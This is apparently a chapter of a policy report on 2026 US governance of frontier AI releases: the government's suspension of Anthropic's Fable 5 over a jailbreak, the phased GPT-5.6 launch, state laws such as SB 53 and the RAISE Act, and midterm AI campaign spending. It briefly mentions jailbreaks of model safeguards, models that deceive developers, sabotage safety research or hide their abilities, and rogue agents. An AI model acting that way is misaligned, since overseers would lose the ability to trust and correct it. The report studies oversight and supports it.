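By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also wrongly blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It presented these as its own commitments, and some extended existing work, so it isn't clear which the government required.

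Lutnick's announcement described weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, the president had declined to create any approval requirement. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

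### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

By June 5, OpenAI had announced that it would comply with the voluntary order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). The framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI had to negotiate the release of GPT-5.6 with individual officials. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the idea of a phased release came from talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Even after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

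OpenAI launched the model on June 26 to a small group of partners. It said publicly that it had previewed the model to the government, was limiting the launch at the government's request, and had told the government who the partners were. Altman went further in a memo to staff, writing that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later and said he had told officials that this wasn't OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement.

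No formal directive to OpenAI is publicly known. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it complied with a polite request from the same government. This is de facto licensing, in which companies don't release models without permission even though no law requires it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to confirming the threat at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

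### The secret framework

The government met its August 1 deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls what they reviewed the current draft, so the final version may still have been subject to change. The White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It is unclear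 whether that was still true in December. In late September, Trump and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The government has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Publishing a benchmark with detailed attack tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them. Neither reason applies to the rules about who decides, how long a review takes, or what a company can do if it disagrees. Keeping those rules secret mainly makes it harder to tell whether officials treat companies equally. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public could not judge whether the model met the government's standard.

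### What officials stood to gain and lose

An official who approves a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital can expect hearings, headlines and perhaps dismissal. Few people will blame that official for benefits lost to a delay. In the worked example, an official blamed only for harm refuses every release. That prediction was wrong for the two models held back in June, which officials allowed out within weeks, at least to some customers.

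A long ban on a leading American model could also have shaken confidence in the whole industry, as Rozenshtein noted, and the administration and its allies had staked a good deal on that industry's growth. The president's electoral position, discussed later, was another reason to avoid a long ban. The government also wanted to use the models itself. On June 5, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

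But the government can satisfy that wish without a public release. Under the arrangement for trusted partners, it can have the model and choose which companies get it, while everyone else waits. Delay then does officials very little harm, because their own agencies are among the first users. However, Trump also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to suitable models. If that programme works, it will reduce the harm that delay does to small defenders, who have the fewest alternatives.

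The administration's motives are harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the June order. After the Fable suspension, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

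Hegseth was pleased by the suspension, but that doesn't prove the quarrel caused it. Lutnick, who signed the letter, runs a different department, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 show that officials were also worried about OpenAI, with which they had no such dispute. Yet officials held talks with OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an ultimatum on a Friday evening. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused a request, that could explain the difference. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its involvement in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

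Officials also knew less than they needed to. Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness led to the recall. CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, in which case Lutnick acted before his best-qualified staff had finished their evaluation.

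CAISI was poorly prepared for the work. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan while on the White House staff, describes its problems in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Senior officials had fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his arrival. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and couldn't communicate with other agencies. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI.

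The government had so little expertise that it may have been acting blindly when it accepted Fable 5 and then refused it within a week. Additional testers would have helped it more than additional legal power, since it had already shown that it could stop a release with its existing powers.

### Ball's case against the delay

Ball wrote his essay in late June, when Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was available to only a few companies. It carries a note that nothing in it represents OpenAI's views, and OpenAI stood to gain from the faster approvals he wanted. He had warned about catastrophic risks while in government, and he criticises colleagues who dismissed them. But he complains that the June order created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the people running it. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard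 they trusted.

The most direct cost he identifies is to the companies, which lose part of the short period in which a new model earns most of its money. The 18-day suspension was more than a third of the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic could still sell its older models, though, and its revenue grew 45% in the following quarter.

Ball worries more about investment. Companies are building data centres expecting to sell AI to the whole world, and few would spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved customers. If investors stopped believing in that market, the damage could spread to power generation and heavy industry. A few weeks of restrictions did no such damage, and investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's listing in November. Ball's argument is much stronger against a permanent system of restricted access than against a short suspension.

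He also argues that delay can make models less safe, because developers learn how safeguards fail by watching large numbers of people use a model, and they can't learn that from a handful of partners. Anthropic's new classifier is some evidence for this, since Amazon's researchers found the flaw in a version Anthropic had released. But if a serious jailbreak appears after a wide release, the harm falls on people outside the company. Expanding access gradually would provide much of the same information at lower risk.

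Ball's political objection may be the most important in the long run. If only the government and large companies can use the best models, people who are already very powerful will gain more power, out of public view. Officials can grant a place on the list of trusted partners as a favour, and a company that wants to stay on the list has a reason not to criticise them.

One of his predictions failed quickly when the government cleared Fable 5 on June 30 without publishing any standard. That is good news for companies worried about endless refusals, but it strengthens his complaint about arbitrary power, because nobody outside the negotiations can say what the next company would have to do to get its model cleared.

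### The case for acting within days

The best defence of the suspension is that someone had to be able to act quickly. Anthropic's trust would first have had to find willing directors. Congress takes months to pass a law, and a court can award damages only after the harm. Lutnick stopped the model three days after its release, and his decision stood despite the company's objections. The suspension worked only because Anthropic hadn't published the weights.

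Checking quickly is most valuable when a danger is serious but uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model costs the public $100 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would cause $20 billion in harm before anyone fixed it. Suspending the model for three days while experts check costs $300 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above 1.5%. Suspending it for eighteen days costs $1.8 billion, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 9%. During the suspension, each test showing that weaker models can do the same thing should lower the estimated chance of a serious jailbreak.

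This justifies a short suspension on thin evidence, but not a long one. If Anthropic's tests were sound, CAISI could have repeated the main ones in a few days, because they only required giving the same tasks to other available models. The government may have had worse findings that it didn't disclose. It told Anthropic little and the public even less, so neither could check whether the suspension was still necessary in its second week.

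Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create a proper framework if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. A statute could keep the speed that made the June letter effective while making the process much less arbitrary. For example, officials could suspend a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a week unless they gave written reasons and a judge or independent panel extended it. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish technical criteria for the models it considers dangerous, a more modest step that needs no new law. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", but the lack of it gives more freedom both to his bureau and to officials with worse reasons for stopping a release.

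## State laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on releasing frontier models, but Congress has not. Legislators in both states first approved bills that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The resulting laws require companies to publish safety rules and follow them, but let the companies decide whether to release a model.

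### The bans that both governors rejected

California's first attempt at such a law was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It mainly covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer could not offer such a model to the public, or use it for much besides training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

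The developer would have judged the risk first, without needing anyone's approval to release the model. It would have had to test the model, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If the attorney general thought the developer had misjudged the risk, he could have asked a court to stop the release. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

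When the bill still asked for "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from certainty, some opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could ever lead to catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that this misreading probably helped persuade legislators to soften the standard to "reasonable care". OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill anyway, saying it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

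In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. He may have found the threshold easier to accept because crossing it has lighter consequences under SB 53, which contains no ban. Newsom said SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive.

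New York's legislature passed its own ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Harm done by a human attacker counted only if the developer had contributed substantially to it and could have foreseen and reasonably prevented it.

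Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that it be amended, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

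The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text, including the ban, and replaced it with text that closely resembles SB 53. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and called the result "a strong and sensible standard", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases may have been in force for about a week that March.

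Hochul had a point about specificity, because no test can measure a small chance of disaster precisely, and developers would have had to guess which risks a court would later call unreasonable. But courts apply standards of reasonable care to carmakers and surgeons without numerical thresholds. Instead of removing the ban, legislators could also have made it more specific, for example by listing capabilities that a company may not release without certain safeguards.

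| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release at unreasonable risk? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whose safety rules apply? | The company's, which must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company's | The company's, which must appropriately reduce the risk | The company's |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
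| Does the act provide for court orders to stop a violation? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's final version requires one thing before release, a statement naming a large developer's main owners and contacts. The developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed this statement. The act gives officials no grounds for rejecting a filing because the model is dangerous, so the requirement only partly resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

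### What the bans would have changed

In the earlier example, the company expects to gain $1 billion more by releasing its model now than by delaying it. The original RAISE Act's $10 million penalty wouldn't have changed that choice, even if the company had been certain to pay it. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $1 billion only if the training run's computing had cost $10 billion.

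The ban would have mattered more than the penalty. Delaware's business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly have their company break the law for profit. A board that had read test results showing an unreasonable risk would have had a legal reason to refuse the release, and staff who objected could have cited a statute.

A court order could also have kept a model off the market, but only if the attorney general had learned of the danger and persuaded a judge before the release. SB 1047 gave developers until 30 days after release to send him their statement of compliance, so he would more often have been trying to withdraw a model than to prevent its release. Withdrawing a model would do little about weights that had already been published.

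### Why SB 53 can reward a weaker promise

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers and how the developer reviews all this before a release. By the day it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

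SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard that a model has to meet. A company could publish results showing that its model was dangerous and release it the same day, unless it had promised in its own framework not to release such a model.

A company that violates its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A court could impose a higher total by counting many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

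The penalty depends on what the company promised. Suppose two companies each give outside testers two weeks with a new model, but one had promised four weeks and the other had promised only to consider outside testing. Only the first has broken the law, although the public got the same protection from both. A sensible lawyer would advise the first company to write a vaguer framework next time, more to avoid an official finding that it broke a safety promise than to save $1 million.

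Companies can weaken their frameworks fairly easily. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the law is worded, a company could drop a requirement, release a model that would have failed it, and publish the change a few weeks later, as long as it didn't mislead anyone in the meantime. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no evidence that the law prompted this, but the law didn't prevent it either. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, urged Anthropic to restore the promise.

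SB 53 also gives companies some reason to make strong promises. A promise the state can enforce is more believable than a voluntary one, so making one may help a company win the trust of customers or staff. Publication also lets people compare frameworks and notice when a company loosens its own. This helps buyers who care about harm to strangers more than it helps the strangers themselves, who often aren't customers.

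### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against models that deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards.

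OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy, but the company also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

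The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the rule ambiguous.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the rule. But if a company can resolve ambiguities in its own favor in a report it publishes with the model, its framework will seldom prevent a release it wants. A court could discourage this by reading unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but apparently not failures to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI.

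No court has ruled on the question, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older state laws, which let him ask for court orders that SB 53 doesn't provide for.

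### Why legislatures don't judge single releases

Legislation moves too slowly to keep up with individual models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Between the vote and the signing, OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced it as its flagship model. The law takes effect more than a year after the signing.

States also have few people who could evaluate a frontier model. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board with experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, none of whom could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have approved regulations and guidance, but not individual models. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services.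 Developers will fund the office, which can require further reports by regulation. It may become the most capable state body in this field, but it also has no power to refuse a release.

Most of what these offices know will come from the companies. Under SB 53, a large developer sends the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It writes the summaries itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. (State proposals for outside audits come up later.)

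Whistleblowers are probably the best of these sources. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure requirements. The law mostly counts an incident as critical only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill partly by limiting several categories of incident to those that cause harm. A regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, and this one became public because the companies involved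 disclosed it.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to dangerous conduct by models still in training or evaluation. The request was a real change for OpenAI, which hadn't supported the bill until Newsom signed it, but it came in the last days of the legislative session, too late for much debate. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by early October Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. It doesn't say whether either bill included OpenAI's proposal.

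Bonta had to use a subpoena to pursue his questions about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when he sued in November, his office said the company still hadn't answered "detailed questions" about them. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively. A legislative committee is unlikely to get a full account in the days before a release if the state's chief law enforcement officer can't get one months after an attack.

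Legislators can still apply public pressure. After OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in asking the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing development. Wiener's office published the appeal, which calls the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot". The lawmakers had to ask because none of their laws let a state official halt the release.

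California also has a financial reason to be lenient with its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus. Californians make up about 12% of the US population, so if a model caused damage evenly across the country, about 88% of it would fall on people outside the state. A governor who cared only about California would therefore undervalue safety for much the same reason a company does. Bonta's suit shows that a state official can act against that financial interest, although the attorney general, unlike the governor, isn't responsible for balancing the budget.

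### Federal efforts to override the states

The Trump administration wants one national standard for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

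An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. SB 53 was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked then, and no federal law overriding California's or New York's is known to have passed since. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

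New York rewrote its act to match California's, and both laws let state officials accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. This weakens the usual argument for overriding state laws, that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, when it is applied to these two laws. The worry is still reasonable about AI law in general.

OpenAI now hopes that states will adopt compatible rules that Congress can later turn into a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, expects a chance to pass that standard in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives, and wants it to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Such a law could do more than SB 53. But if Congress only copied SB 53 and overrode any other state rules, no state could bring back the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

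## Elections: voters, campaign money and the 2026 US midterms

Elected officials get no share of the revenue from a model. They answer to voters for jobs, prices, public safety and the country's standing in the world, but only on fixed election dates. In principle, officials should be better than companies at weighing a model's harms and benefits to people who have never bought it, such as hospital patients, because those people can vote.

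In the worked example, the official blamed only for harm refused every release, while the official facing an election released the model immediately. Real officials could resemble either, depending on what voters notice and reward. Some of the best evidence on this comes from natural disasters, where governments also choose between preventing harm and paying for it afterwards.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

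Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their basic equation is

$$V_{ct} = \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_D D_{ct} + \beta_R R_{ct} + \beta_P P_{ct} + \beta_V V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$$

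where $V_{ct}$ is the percentage of the vote that the president's party won in county $c$ in election $t$. $D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending over the previous three years, each measured as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The term $\gamma_c$ absorbs lasting differences between counties and $\eta_t$ absorbs national swings, so the estimates come from changes within each county. The last term, $u_{ct}$, is whatever the equation can't explain.

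When Healy and Malhotra also controlled for earlier preparedness spending, they estimated the coefficients on relief ($\beta_R$) and preparedness ($\beta_P$) at 0.454 and −0.136. Only $\beta_R$ differs clearly from zero, so they detected no electoral gain from preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000.

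Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear, though the next project might save less. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for clearing debris from a whole town. They also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished in one term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably doesn't explain why preparedness went unrewarded.

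In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that voters care about disaster prevention but rarely hear about it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked each to rate four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had or hadn't increased spending on prevention or relief. Any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

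The two results are compatible because the survey told people exactly what the governor had done, whereas real voters have to find out for themselves. Giving the responsible answer in a survey also doesn't raise a respondent's taxes, so 3.3 may be too high. But voters usually approve prevention when it is on the ballot. They passed 82% of the state referendums on disaster preparedness that Gilens and colleagues found, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

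Holding back a dangerous model is like disaster preparedness. The benefit is spread across the whole population, and nobody can point to an attack it prevented. If Gilens and colleagues are right, an official could still win votes for it by making the decision visible. In August, the White House kept the contents of its testing framework secret, so voters can't reward it for those safeguards. Money for workers who lose their jobs to AI would be more like disaster relief and, judging by Healy and Malhotra's evidence, would win more votes than holding back a model.

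The comparison with disaster prevention is imperfect. Holding back a model takes something away from people who want to use it, which a levee generally doesn't. Voters might well blame a president whose staff had cleared a model that criminals then used, though they wouldn't blame a president for causing a hurricane. And because a release reaches the whole country at once, researchers can't compare counties as Healy and Malhotra did.

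A frightening enough event can also change what voters want. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after September 11, 2001, as a kind of prevention on which governments may even have overspent. But the effect can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though some of the drop is because the second survey counted only first choices. Demand for caution about AI after the Hugging Face attack could fade in the same way.

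### What Americans told pollsters

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults called the pace "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast".

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In the poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. When asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose keeping the US ahead of the rest of the world.

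Voters may see those two aims as compatible. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that same week, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that people wanted to slow AI without stopping it. Most also thought the US must develop it faster than China. Politicians can therefore quote the survey to argue for or against a pause.

Officials can learn little about how voters would view a particular release from their support for slowing "AI development". Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object if the government withholds a finished model for six months, especially if they wanted to use it at work. Voters also disagree about who should decide. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the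 president, whose administration held back two models six months later.

Support for regulation in general is broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended in early October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter rules, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

It is harder to say how many people voted on the issue. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the same poll say the question covered AI as well as data centres. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters also put data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according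 to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Opposition to data centres is an imperfect guide to what voters think about releasing models, because many opponents would object just as strongly to a data centre that ran perfectly safe models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage when explaining their views, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

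### Two networks of political committees

Much of the campaign money on both sides came from people with a financial interest in AI. It went largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national rules that would override state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates the industry disliked. Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight.

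Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission filings, puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million. HR NEWS attributes that total to the network's own accounting and says its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network's nonprofit arm can also run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so the filings don't fully show the network's funding. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election.

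| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
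| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

The win rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a WIRED report, says that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost.

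Anthropic's donations may reflect concern about safety, but they could also help its business, because new rules would burden smaller competitors more. The industry's opponents of regulation were also divided. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 while Brockman's money was helping to fight state AI laws.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first major target. He ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, so the primary on June 23 effectively decided the seat. The group said it didn't oppose AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

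It spent more than $8 million against Bores. Committees that favoured AI safety spent over $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million of that came from a committee in the Public First network, and $3.3 million from one funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by four or five percentage points.

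This was a victory for the industry's committee, but perhaps not for its views on regulation. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government contracts, and for the support he received from rival committees. Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million on his behalf. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

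The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous. His odds of winning on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. Much of the money for him arrived after polls had begun to tighten, so its effect is equally hard to measure.

Legislators in other states would still have learned that sponsoring an AI law can attract $8 million in hostile advertising. That threat could discourage them from sponsoring a bill even if the advertising changes few votes. But the race also cost the industry's side donations. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again.

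### The November results

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. By then, opponents could attack a candidate for being backed by AI money.

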